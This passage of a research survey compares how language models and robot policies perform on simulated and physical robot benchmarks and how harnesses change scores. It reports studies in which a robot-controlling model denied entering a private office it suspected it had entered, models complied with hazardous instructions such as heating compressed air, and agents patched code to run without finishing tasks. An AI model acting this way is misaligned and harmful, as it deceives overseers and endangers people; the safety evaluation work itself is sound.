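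|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paimon | Robot policy | 89.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied | Robot policy | 89.1 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 79.8 | 76.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Language model | 96.6 | 82.5 | 46.7 | 79.3 | 76.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Language model | 99.4 | 78.3 | 45.9 | 80.4 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Language model | 95.5 | 77.7 | 40.0 | 70.4 | 70.9 |
| DM0.5 | Robot policy | 84.4 | 61.5 | 63.7 | 73.4 | 70.8 |
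| Gemini 4 Argon | Language model | 85.9 | 69.4 | 38.8 | 73.4 | 66.9 |
| GigaBrain-0.7 | Robot policy | 81.7 | 47.3 | 63.2 | 68.0 | 65.0 |

The best language models scored within two points of the best policy overall. Three of the four language models beat every policy in the table at following instructions and at spatial reasoning. But at manipulation, even the weakest policy beat the best language model by more than 16 points. Training may explain some of that lead, since the policies kept their own training and settings while the language models had no training for the tasks.

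The language models' manipulation scores also varied widely by task. They scored between 68 and 86 at opening a door, but no more than 20 at clearing a desk and no more than 7 at sorting a continuous series of items. Weak handling also affected the spatial track, where all four models scored zero at stacking bowls, mainly because they kept failing to grip the rims.

Poor images caused the largest drop on the robustness track. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 96 to 18 when the cameras lost frames, had partly covered lenses or produced noisy pictures, while Claude Opus 5.5's fell only from 97 to 76. Rewording the instructions lowered the models' scores by 9 to 18 points, which is surprisingly large for systems whose main strength is language.

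Huang, Wang and colleagues think most of the manipulation failures happened because the models didn't understand how to handle particular objects. When GPT-6 Astra had to hold a pot, for example, it first approached with its grippers poorly aligned. With detailed advice about gripping both handles, it held the pot more steadily, which suggests that the arms were capable of the task and the problem was how the model used them.

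*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang et al., 2026) examined failures one action at a time in GPT-6 Astra's attempts at 12 manipulation benchmarks. Astra stated the purpose of each action, such as closing the gripper on an eraser. It also judged from camera images whether each action had achieved its purpose and, if not, why. These judgements agreed closely with human labels for 400 actions.

The robots failed most often at grasping or keeping hold of objects. In tasks with tight tolerances, the main problem was lining the parts up. Only 0.2% of failed actions involved an object, category or order that contradicted the agent's stated purpose. This figure probably understates how often the models choose badly, because an agent that chooses the wrong bottle, states that choice and fetches the bottle counts as successful.

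Astra was good at recovering from mistakes. About half of its successful attempts included at least one failed action, and it eventually corrected 57.7% of its failures. Recovery is often harder for policies that learn by imitating demonstrations, because one mistake can put the robot in a situation that none of the demonstrations covered. Mistakes still lowered Astra's success rate, from 75.1% in attempts without a failed action to 40.3% in those with one or two.

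### The last condition

A robot task often has several conditions, and a model may meet all but one. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Embodied Agent Arena to find out which conditions models miss. It has 1,000 cases from 32 existing sources and a new set of geometry problems. Some cases are questions about images, such as which of two objects is closer or where a hand should hold a tool. Others are interactive. In the planning tasks, the agent combines ready-made operations, for example to heat an object and put it in the right place. In the manipulation tasks, it controls an arm and gripper.

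These are the results for six of the ten agents:

| Agent | Spatial questions | Planning | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 69.4% | 80.3% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6% | 70.1% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.5% | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| Claude Fable | 62.0% | 63.7% | 24.7% |
| Qwen-Max | 68.9% | 36.9% | 9.3% |
| Qwen-27B | 48.0% | 19.1% | 11.0% |

Qwen-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered spatial questions about as well as Astra but completed less than a quarter as many manipulation tasks. Opus 5.5 had the highest manipulation score, but each agent attempted each of the 182 tasks only once, so the gaps between the top three could easily be due to chance. The agents also had somewhat different limits on how long they could run.

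In one type of failure, an agent walked up to a seat and gave the command to sit, but didn't end up on it. In another, it placed an object on the outside of a fixture instead of in its basin. Giving agents more computation didn't reliably help. They sometimes repaired their code so that it ran but still didn't complete the task, and when they reviewed their own answers, they could change a correct judgement to a wrong one.

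### A humanoid with household chores

The dishwasher test described earlier is one of ten tasks in AA-Robotics-Sim, which Artificial Analysis released in November 2026. All ten use the same humanoid and the same number of practice and scored attempts. In three tasks, the model works out an answer and then carries it out by hand. It plays a melody on a toy piano, adds a number on an abacus, or finds a checkmate in one move and makes it on the board. The other seven are putting a box on a shelf, loading a dish, loading laundry, fitting a part onto a cart, pouring water through a coffee dripper, watering plants, and walking to a goal without disturbing a package.

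GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 71.0 out of 100, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 53.7. Astra fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Fable in 43 and Sol in 41. The rest of each score is partial credit. Astra's other 39 attempts earned an average of about 26 points.

Success rates differed sharply between tasks. In every walking attempt, every model reached the goal without moving the package, and most models played the whole melody in most of their piano attempts. Astra succeeded in every attempt at the walking, piano, abacus and cart tasks, which account for 40 of its 61 successes. But only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack across 90 attempts by nine models. In the laundry task, no model finished an attempt with any items in the washing machine.

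Piano keys and abacus beads are rigid and stay attached to the instrument, so the robot only has to push in the right place. A dish has to stay in the robot's grip all the way to the rack. Laundry adds another difficulty because it changes shape whenever the robot touches it.

### Whole jobs

A chore such as loading a dish is only a small part of a job. Robots' Last Exam, a benchmark that opened to the public on 28 November 2026, tests models on complete work tasks in simulated workplaces, including making milk tea, preparing coffee and scanning goods at a till. According to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026), a model starts with roughly the information a new employee would have. It is told what to deliver but isn't given a list of steps.

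The simulation includes details that affect later steps. Pressing on coffee grounds compacts them, which changes how the coffee comes out. The till registers an item only if the barcode is in the scanner's view. Before adding a job to the exam, the designers checked that a reference agent with access to the simulator's internal data could complete it, so every job is possible in principle.

Nine models attempted 16 jobs in two versions. In the first, the model controlled two free-floating grippers and movable cameras. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. In the second, the model controlled a simulated two-armed robot on a mobile base. No model completed any of the jobs in this version.

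The difference suggests that controlling a whole body was a serious obstacle in itself. A floating gripper can go almost anywhere, while a robot has to move its base close enough and find joint angles that put its hand in the right place. But even with the floating gripper, the best model failed at 11 of the 16 jobs. Each model tried each job only once, so a gap of one or two jobs is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

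Testers also gave the models 80 shorter subtasks, each starting from a correct intermediate state. Opus 5.5 completed 48.75% of these, and GPT-6 Astra completed more than 20%, although it finished no whole jobs. In a whole job, the model has to continue from the results of its own earlier steps, such as a cup it left slightly out of place.

Such a drop is expected even if a model has no special weakness at long jobs. If a job has five steps and the model succeeds at each 48.75% of the time, independently, it completes the job only about 3% of the time. Opus 5.5 completed two jobs out of 16, or 12.5%, which is better than this rough calculation predicts. Its successful steps were probably concentrated in the easier jobs. Improving single steps would help a lot, because with 90% success at each step, the same calculation gives 59% for the job.

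About 38% of Fable 5.2's requests in the whole jobs were for writing code or handling files, including processing images so that it could see more clearly. GPT-6.2 Astra, Qwen4-Max and Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote no code and spent 83% to 87% of their requests on movement commands. Writing code may help explain Fable's lead, but nobody tested Fable without it.

### On physical robots

Success in a simulator might depend on errors in its physics. Robots' Last Exam checked this for three tasks: pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag. GPT-6 Astra wrote the control programs, which ran unchanged in the simulator and on a matching physical robot. The physical robot succeeded in 85.6% of attempts, and its success rates were 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in the simulator. The loss is fairly small, but the comparison covers three short tasks and none of the whole jobs.

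Artificial Analysis tested models on physical robot arms in its laboratory for AA-Robotics v0.1, a preview from a month before it released the humanoid test. Other trials on physical arms show a similar divide between rough and precise movements. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Huang, Wang and colleagues found that Astra could pick up and stack blocks with a physical two-armed robot. When it tried to fold a towel, it repeatedly missed the cloth until it received readings from a depth sensor. It still could not fold a garment in several stages.

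Newer models soon did better. The robotics company XDOF runs Ember-0, a set of 16 tasks for physical two-armed robots, and repeats each task 30 times. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), average success rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model was also the first to tie a knot in a rope and to spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed all 143 valid attempts at these tasks. Despite the laundry results, then, these models can now do some tasks with soft materials.

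Language models have also become very good at setting up robots. In the first phase of *Project Fetch* (Anthropic, 2025), eight researchers with no expertise in robotics split into two teams and programmed robot dogs to fetch beach balls. Only one team could use Claude. In the second phase (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, *Project Fetch*, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands.

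The work included connecting to the dog's camera and laser sensor and writing a program to detect the ball. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the team without Claude had taken 361 minutes and the team with Claude 181. Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes and 35 seconds. The earlier Opus 4.1, working alone, had got stuck connecting to the robot.

Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It moved the robot dog behind the ball but couldn't control its pushes well enough to bring the ball back. People had managed this with a hand controller after some practice, but they had also failed when they tried to program it. A researcher with more robotics experience did write a program that worked.

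### Time and money

A language model can understand a task and still be too slow to be useful. GPT-6 Astra pauses for seconds at a time to decide on its next movement. When it directly controlled a four-legged robot's walking, which required 50 commands per second, it lasted only five seconds.

The delays add up even in easy tasks. In a small RoboColiseum experiment, Astra completed nine of ten instruction tasks, most of which only involved picking up the right object. The tasks took 32.5 minutes on average, and putting a block in a box took more than an hour. The harness made a large difference to these times. Without information about the gripper's shape, Astra completed seven of the ten tasks and took 68 minutes on average. When it set joint angles directly, it completed eight and took about 20 minutes. Astra attempted each task only once, so the differences in time are more convincing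 than the differences in success.

In Robots' Last Exam, Fable 5.2 took about five hours on each job. It processed about 54 million input tokens (pieces of text or image data) and generated about 850,000. Five hours is too long for a customer to wait for a coffee, and the computation would cost far more than the drink.

Costs may fall quickly. Playground projects that, if the pace since September 2026 continues, within a year the top system will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading physical benchmark, each in minutes and for about $12. That would be a big improvement, but $12 is still a lot for one small chore. The projection relies on only three months of unusually fast progress.

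Writing a program once and running it many times would avoid some of the delay. Another option is for a fast robot policy to propose movements and a language model to correct them. Zeyu Shen, a robotics researcher at Princeton, told Williams that a robot would probably need a small model on board anyway, because Astra is too large to run there and the internet connection may fail. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thought it entirely possible that one large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement.

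### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. People now call this Moravec's paradox, because the skills that seem easiest to people are the hardest for machines. He argued that evolution had been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, much longer than abstract reasoning, so people use these skills without noticing how complicated they are.

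Project Fetch supports the paradox well because it includes people. Opus 4.7 was many times faster than the human teams at programming, which most people find difficult, but couldn't nudge a ball home, which people learned with a little practice. The comparison is imperfect because the model had to steer through a program, while people used a hand controller. The other tests fit the same pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra can get a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 but can't load a washing machine. A roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* says that in making tea, putting the steps in order is easy, and the difficulty begins with picking up the teapot.

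One argument against the paradox is that models have become better at moving robots as their general abilities have improved. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, but the leading policy's odds of success then rose 21-fold in three months. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) rates every benchmark in its comparison except RoboDojo as saturated. If movement were a completely separate problem, better general models should not have helped this much. However, OpenAI has returned to robotics, so its newer models may have had some robot training.

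The models also have no sense of touch, see two small pictures and must wait several seconds between movements. A person would probably drop plates too under those conditions. Some failures disappear when the conditions improve, as the failure with the towel did when a depth sensor was added. But better sensors alone can't solve the problem, because dedicated policies did much better than language models at manipulation on RoboColiseum.

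Those policies point to another explanation, a shortage of suitable data. People have written down an enormous amount of reasoning, but they rarely record how their fingers move when they pick up a sock. According to the roboticist in Scientific American, Physical Intelligence's robots can insert keys and spread peanut butter with only cameras for sensing, after people have demonstrated each task hundreds of times by remote control. If data is the main obstacle, movement may be no harder to learn than reasoning, although developers still have good reason to call it harder because they have to collect the demonstrations.

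Moravec's claim about movement has held up better than his claim about perception, especially for grasping, alignment and handling soft materials. Recognising objects was once a central example of what machines couldn't do, but the best language models now pick out the right block almost every time on RoboColiseum. Perception in a wider sense is less reliable, as Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that Claude models often failed to understand their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot.

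The scores can't show how large the remaining gap is, because 80% on a planning test and 42% on a manipulation test depend on which tasks the designers chose. In the Embodied Agent Arena, Opus 5.5 scored almost the same on planning and manipulation. Moravec's standard of comparison, a one-year-old child, partly avoids this problem. A child of about that age can't make a latte or load a dishwasher properly, but can usually pick up a sock and drop it into a box. None of the nine models tested on the simulated humanoid got an item of laundry into the drum and left it there.

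## Do results in one kind of test predict results in another?

If written tests could predict how well models control robots, testers could skip most of the expensive robot trials. They may want to predict which of two models will control a robot better, or a single model's success rate, such as whether it will load the dishwasher nine times out of ten or only once.

A test can predict how models will rank on another test without predicting their actual scores. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 60% on a written test and 25%, 20% and 10% on a robot test. Each robot score is half the written score minus 20 points, so the correlation is exactly 1, but the model that gets 90% of the written questions right fails three out of four robot attempts. Correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a large gap between them doesn't lower it. To predict the robot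 scores, testers also need the formula relating them to the written scores, which they can learn only by giving some models the robot test.

Such a gap is likely when a robot task requires everything the written test does and another skill as well. If models understand different shares of the tasks but all drop 60% of the objects they pick up, those that understand more will still succeed more often. The ranking stays the same, but no model can succeed in more than 40% of attempts.

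### How the choice of systems changes the answer

Many researchers report a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the systems. Without ties, the formula is

$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$

Here $n$ is the number of systems and $d_i$ is the difference between system $i$'s places in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1.

In the RoboColiseum scores from the previous section, for example, the four dedicated robot policies rank in the same order for following instructions and for manipulation, so $\rho$ is 1. Among the four language models, only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra change places, so $\rho$ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. But when all eight systems are ranked together, the squared differences in rank add up to 104 and $\rho$ falls to −0.24.

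The correlation changes sign because the language models are mostly better at following instructions, while the policies are all better at handling objects. Four systems are too few for a reliable estimate, but the example shows that a correlation among language models may not hold for other designs.

### Coding scores and robot ratings

In November 2026, Playground made the largest comparison, covering 21 language models. It compared each model's average percentile on 13 coding benchmarks with its rating in an index of robot benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.9. The real uncertainty is greater because several of the models come from the same companies. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.81 means that the better coder of two models is also the better robot controller about four times out of five.

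Coding and robot scores are linked because language models often control robots by writing programs, which makes a robot test partly a coding test. The link is therefore weak evidence for a single general ability behind both scores, and a written history test might predict robot control much less well.

Playground sells evaluations, so it would benefit if companies believed that written tests couldn't replace robot tests. If anything, the 0.81 is evidence that they could.

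Other kinds of written test may predict robot control too. Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*, compared six models' scores on RoboDojo, a simulated manipulation benchmark, with their scores on four general benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Link with RoboDojo score |
|---|---|---|
| ERQA | Reasoning about physical scenes | Positive, particularly strong |
| MMMU-Pro | Understanding images | Positive, particularly strong |
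| LiveCodeBench v6 | Writing code | Positive |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Finding things on a computer screen | Positive, weaker |

The researchers suggest that ScreenSpot-Pro is a weaker guide because a screen is flat, while a robot has to locate objects in three dimensions. That is plausible, but six models are too few to establish it. A correlation across six models has to exceed about 0.81 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and differences between correlations are even harder to confirm.

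Yuan and colleagues examined the mistakes of 13 models and found four common problems: misunderstanding images, failing to match the same point in two camera views, miscalculating positions, and choosing awkward grips. Older Qwen models from Alibaba made errors, such as reversing a coordinate conversion, in 47% to 82% of their geometric calculations. GPT-5.6 Sol made them in 0.7%, yet it completed only 19% of the tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol was the best model at matching points between views, but it still failed in 31.5% of its attempts.

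A single problem, such as a bad calculation, can make a robot task fail. Coding skill will therefore predict robot scores well while bad calculations cause most failures. Once most models calculate correctly, their coding scores can keep improving without much effect on their robot scores.

Some models fail at every task, which also limits prediction. Every Qwen model tested from before version 3.8 completed none of the tasks, including one with 122 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The newer Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion, completed 8%. A developer could see written test scores rise over several generations of models while the robot success rate stayed at zero and then suddenly rose.

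Robot tests don't always rank models the same way either. In the experiments by Berman and colleagues, GPT-5.4 was the only model that consistently trained a good policy for a simulated pinball game, but it did relatively poorly when it controlled the game in other ways. From Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, the score for walking a robot dog around invisible walls fell from 15% to 3%, while the score for correcting an incomplete turn rose by 24 points. It would therefore be unreasonable to expect a written test to predict "robot skill" precisely.

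### When training breaks the pattern

To check whether the link held for newer models, Playground also fitted a trend to the 13 models released before October 2026 and compared later models with it. Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3.1 Pro were close to the trend. GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating was 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted, and Claude Fable 5.2's was 190 points higher.

On this scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra's odds were therefore about nine times what the trend predicted, and Fable's about three times. These are large errors, but they barely affect the rank correlation, because a model that comes first in both rankings counts as perfect agreement whether it leads the robot ratings by 10 points or 400.

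The misses are easier to see in two upgrades:

| Upgrade | Change in coding percentile | Change in robot rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 79 to 86 | +317 |
| Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon | 64 to 84 | +70 |

Anyone who relied on coding scores would have expected Google's model to make the bigger improvement with robots.

The upper limit of the percentile scale can't explain most of GPT-6.2 Astra's distance from the trend, because Gemini 4 Carbon's percentile is almost as high and Carbon stayed near the trend. The limit could explain some of it, since a model near the top of the coding tests has little room to rise, while its robot rating has no upper limit.

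Playground suggests that the leading companies trained their models specifically to use robots. If so, that would explain the break in the pattern, because robot training can raise robot scores sharply while barely changing the others. Training for a written exam could break the pattern in the opposite direction.

The evidence that robot training caused the jump is indirect. Playground also accounted for general intelligence, using an Artificial Analysis index, and the two models still rated 362 and 186 points above the trend. But neither coding scores nor a broad index isolates the ability to judge where things are in an image, which Yuan and colleagues found to be important. Better vision could have caused the same jump without any robot training. Researchers could test this by adding ERQA and MMMU-Pro scores to the forecast.

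Coding scores did not predict the performance of the two leading models, which buyers and regulators most want to know about. A high rating also doesn't show how often a model succeeds. The best language model fully completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, which uses physical robots. Each completed task takes around 30 minutes and costs $115 in model use.

### The same situation in words and in action

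All these comparisons use different tasks for the written test and the robot test. Researchers can remove that difference by presenting the same situation in both tests. Bhamidipaty and colleagues did this in December 2026, using six everyday scenarios to test the five latest generally available Claude models.

In their written answers, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. With the simulated robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these figures aren't estimates of how often they would happen in a real home or office.

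The written results varied too little between models to predict a ranking, and they gave a misleading idea of the level of performance. The researchers attribute the mismatch to the models often misreading their surroundings. A written scenario states that there is a toddler in the room, while a robot's camera may show only a small shape behind a chair.

This experiment measures conduct as well as ability. Better vision would help a model that mistakes a knife for a spoon, because that model lacks an ability. It might not help when a model is dishonest, for example when it denies entering the office despite suspecting that it did. If a score counts both as failures, a developer can't tell from the score which problem to fix.

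Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, tried to separate the two problems. Their benchmark, RoboHarm, has five hazardous instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a lithium power bank in water. Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google received the instructions in several ways:

| What the model had to do | Share refused |
|---|---|
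| Write instructions for a user | 73% |
| Write a plan, having been told that it controls a robot | 84% |
| Write robot code, without images | 25% |
| Move simulated robot arms, using camera images | 19% |
| Move the arms with a list of the objects as well | 18% |

The list did not make the models refuse more often, which suggests that they didn't comply only because they failed to recognise the objects. Given the same list, the models refused to put the power bank in water in 68 of 70 samples when they only had to write a plan, but never refused when they controlled the arms.

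In the records from a physical robot, the most common pattern was that the model had misidentified the object. But some models named the object correctly and didn't consider what would happen to it. In the 174 physical trials where models complied with the burner instruction, they never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models mention these dangers when asked in text. A written test can therefore show that a model knows something without showing that it will use that knowledge.

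Refusals of written requests were also a poor guide to which models would refuse most often on the physical robot. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every written request, more than any other model, but none of its robot trials. The evidence covers only five tasks with one wording each. The result doesn't conflict with the link between coding and robot skill, because refusals don't measure skill. A model's written work may predict what it can do with a robot better than what it will agree to do.

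### Does practice in one kind of test help in another?

Correlations can't show whether two kinds of test depend on the same ability. A more direct check is to improve a system using one set of tasks, then test it on different ones. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Trinity* with a varied set of tests, but they changed only the harness and kept the same model, Claude Opus 5.

Their system started with 28 training benchmarks, including card games, puzzles, questions about videos and two simulated robot tasks. It analysed the model's failures and grouped the benchmarks by the abilities they required. Memory Maze and a billiards simulator, for example, went into the same group because both required the agent to keep track of what it had seen and to check its moves against the rules. The system then built simple practice worlds for each group and used the results to write modules,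 small programs that give the model advice during a task. It repeated the process four times.

The researchers kept another 18 benchmarks out of this process. The average score on them rose from 37.45 to 63.61 out of 100. Two of the 18 used physical robots. In one, a humanoid had to walk through an office and touch the desk beside a white fan. In the other, a two-armed robot had to find out whether there was a cube under any of three cups. The model failed all ten attempts at each task with the original harness and succeeded in six out of ten at each with the final one.

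The cup task suggests that the model got better at checking the evidence before answering. With the original harness, it reported that there was no cube without having looked under one of the cups, but with the new one, it checked the cups until it saw the cube. Such checking is just as useful in a card game or a video quiz, so practice on those could plausibly help a robot.

But these benchmarks were less new to the system than "unseen" suggests. Simulated versions of both robot tasks were among the 28 training benchmarks. The model also practised every benchmark five times before the scored attempts and kept notes. With the original harness, these notes alone raised the average on the 18 benchmarks from 37.45 to 48.67. The final scores also use whichever version of the harness turned out best for each task. When an agent had to choose the version in advance, the average was 60.96.

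The gains were also uneven. Scores rose from 42 to 90 on PHYRE, a set of physics puzzles, but only from 32.5 to 36.8 on DiG-bench, the text games about discovering rules. In a separate test on the training benchmarks, adding a module for an ability the tasks required raised the average score by 19 points, while adding an irrelevant module raised it by one. These results suggest that practice on one task helps with another when both need the same skill, and that there was little general improvement beyond that.

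Tang and colleagues used many kinds of training task at once, so their results can't show how much written training alone would help a model control a robot. Answering that would require the experiment suggested earlier, in which only one of two copies of a model gets written training before both try to control a robot.

### From simulated robots to physical ones

Testers would save the most money if simulated robots could replace physical ones. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined this in *WorldArena 2.0* with six world models, which are AI systems that predict what a camera will see next. The researchers used the predictions to choose robot movements and to create training data for robot policies. They measured success on two simulated benchmarks, RoboTwin 2.0 and LIBERO, and on a physical two-armed robot that had to pour water and wipe a table.

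| Comparison | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin and LIBERO | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| LIBERO and the physical robot | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| RoboTwin and the physical robot | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the results were unrelated. None of the three correlations is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Results from the two simulators seem to agree more closely with each other than with results from the physical robot, but six models are too few to confirm this.

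The physical scores are also very imprecise because each is based on ten attempts. Many are zero, but a model that fails all ten could still have a true success rate of up to about 28%. The world model CogVideoX succeeded in no more than 2% of attempts on LIBERO, but when it planned the physical robot's movements, the robot wiped the table in five out of ten attempts. With TesserAct, which had scored 34% to 38% on LIBERO, the robot succeeded in three out of ten. The difference between five and three could easily be luck, so it is weak evidence that the models' ranking reversed.

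Each platform had its own tasks, so a weak correlation between platforms might come mostly from differences in the tasks rather than from simulation. Pouring real water and moving a simulated bowl, for example, differ in the task itself as well as the physics. Jin and colleagues treat their correlations as descriptive and recommend testing physical robots directly.

Results from Yuan and colleagues show again how rankings and levels can come apart. They tested GPT-6 Astra, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and a vision-language-action model called π0.5 on 19 physical tasks, and compared the first two with π0.5's published score in simulation:

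| System | Simulation | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.9 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.4 | 53.5 |
| π0.5 | 11.4 | 47.8 |

The three systems rank in the same order in both tests, although this would happen by chance one time in six. Their scores are very different, and are higher in the physical test. Because the physical tasks were different, the higher scores don't mean that the real world was easier for the robots. The language models also had depth sensors on the physical robot, and π0.5 had trained on ten hours of demonstrations for each task it practised.

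Simulations predict physical results much better when they copy the physical scene. Sun and colleagues rebuilt their five scenes in a simulator with the same robot. The six models tested in both settings refused in 19% of the simulated trials and 18% of the 612 physical ones, and the rates also matched fairly well for individual models. Refusals are probably easy to reproduce because they usually happen before the robot touches anything.

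Tang and colleagues also built copies of their office and their table with cups, where success depended on movement. They tested five versions of the harness, with ten attempts each:

| Version | Desk, simulated | Desk, physical | Cups, simulated | Cups, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| 3 | 80% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
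| 4 | 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The physical rate was never higher than the simulated rate and never more than 20 points lower. The rules differed slightly, since the physical robot could push a cup aside instead of lifting it. The drop from simulation to the physical robot was similarly modest for the three short tasks in Robots' Last Exam.

For simple tasks like these, testers could run most attempts in a close simulation of the scene and use fewer physical attempts to measure how much performance drops on the real robot. They would have to measure the drop again for tasks that depend more on contact, because a simulator accurate enough for touching a desk may be badly wrong about how a wet shirt folds.

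## What makes scores from the three kinds of test hard to compare?

A score depends on the test conditions as well as the model. For a written test, these are mainly the wording of the question, the answer format and the marking rules. A robot test adds cameras, tools, time limits, hardware and the state of the room, and two groups of testers rarely choose the same setup.

### One model, two harnesses

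On the robot benchmark RoboDojo, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.97 out of 100 with one harness and 51.90 with another. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, in five groups that test memory, precision, long sequences of steps, changes of scene, and unfamiliar instructions. The overall score is the average of the five group scores and includes credit for partly finished tasks.

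Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, reported the lower score, using a harness called RoboProbe. Yuan and colleagues got the higher one with their own harness, uni-robot-agent. Both groups set the model to medium reasoning effort, but they made different choices about almost everything else:

| | RoboProbe | uni-robot-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Camera calibration | No | Yes |
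| Ways to act | One movement command per turn | Movement and perception tools, and the model's own code |
| Feedback after a movement | New images and the distance from the target | The same, plus the reason the movement stopped |
| Old images | Only the latest two sets kept | A longer run of recent images kept |
| Task description | Official instruction and a list of the scoring stages | Official instruction and clarifications of unclear rules |
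| Limit per attempt | 100 model calls | 3 hours |
| Attempts per task | 50 | 6 |
| Tasks fully completed | 22.48% | 46.67% |
| Score | 28.97 | 51.90 |

Camera calibration is a set of numbers that give each camera's position, direction and lens properties. With it, a model can find the same point in two images and calculate its position in three dimensions. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, Astra scored 55.83 with calibration and depth readings, 55.04 with calibration alone, and 31.29 with neither.

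The last figure is close to the RoboProbe score, so calibration may explain most of the gap. But the match could be partly a coincidence, because Astra attempted each task only once in this experiment and the other differences could raise or lower the score. For example, RoboProbe's list of scoring stages may have helped the model, while its limit of 100 calls may have hurt it.

The gap also varies between groups of tasks. Astra's memory score rose from 43 with RoboProbe to 81 with uni-robot-agent, but its score for coping with changed scenes rose only from 33 to 37. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that when a harness discards old images, the memory tasks partly measure the harness.

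The clarifications filled real gaps in the instructions. In one task, the robot presses red buttons a certain number of times and confirms with a blue one, but the official instructions don't say clearly when to confirm. In another, it builds a tower without being told how to arrange the blocks and boards. A model can fail such a task by guessing the rule wrongly. Yuan and colleagues report no run without the clarifications, so the effect of adding them is unknown.

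Chance can explain only a little of the 23-point difference between Astra's two scores. Yuan and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-Flash-Next 50 times on every version of every task, then repeatedly drew six attempts per version at random. The score was between about 31 and 39 in 95% of the draws, so a score based on six attempts per version can be off by about four points.

A change of harness can reverse a ranking. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 31.39 with uni-robot-agent, higher than Astra's 28.97 with RoboProbe. When both models used the same harness, Astra scored much higher, by 28.97 to 1.90 with RoboProbe and by 51.90 to 31.39 with uni-robot-agent.

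Testers should run every model through the same harness, and preferably the same two, since a single harness may suit one model better. ARC Prize already uses two setups for ARC-AGI-3.

### How much of the ability the interface supplies

If a robot accepts the command "pick up the mug", its software already handles the grasping. *LIBERO-Agent* (Diao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a simulated benchmark designed to leave as much of this work as possible to the model. The model decides which camera images and sensor readings to look at, analyses them with its own tools, and sends short sequences of small gripper movements instead of calling ready-made skills.

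Even then, the choice of sensors had a large effect. Diao and colleagues gave three models ten short tasks, such as closing a drawer or wiping up a spill, with three sets of inputs:

| Inputs | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, joint angles and gripper position | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| The same, plus readings of speed and force | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| The same, plus calibrated depth | 70% | 30% | 20% |

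The richest inputs helped Astra complete four more tasks and the other two models two more each, which doubled Astra's lead over Opus. This suggests that adding a fixed number of points to every model's score can't correct for the effect of a harness, although the test had only ten tasks, so a single task changes a score by 10 points.

Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Embo-Harness*, changed one part of a harness at a time and kept whatever worked best. They used GPT-6 Astra throughout, with 20 simulated tabletop tasks and three attempts at each:

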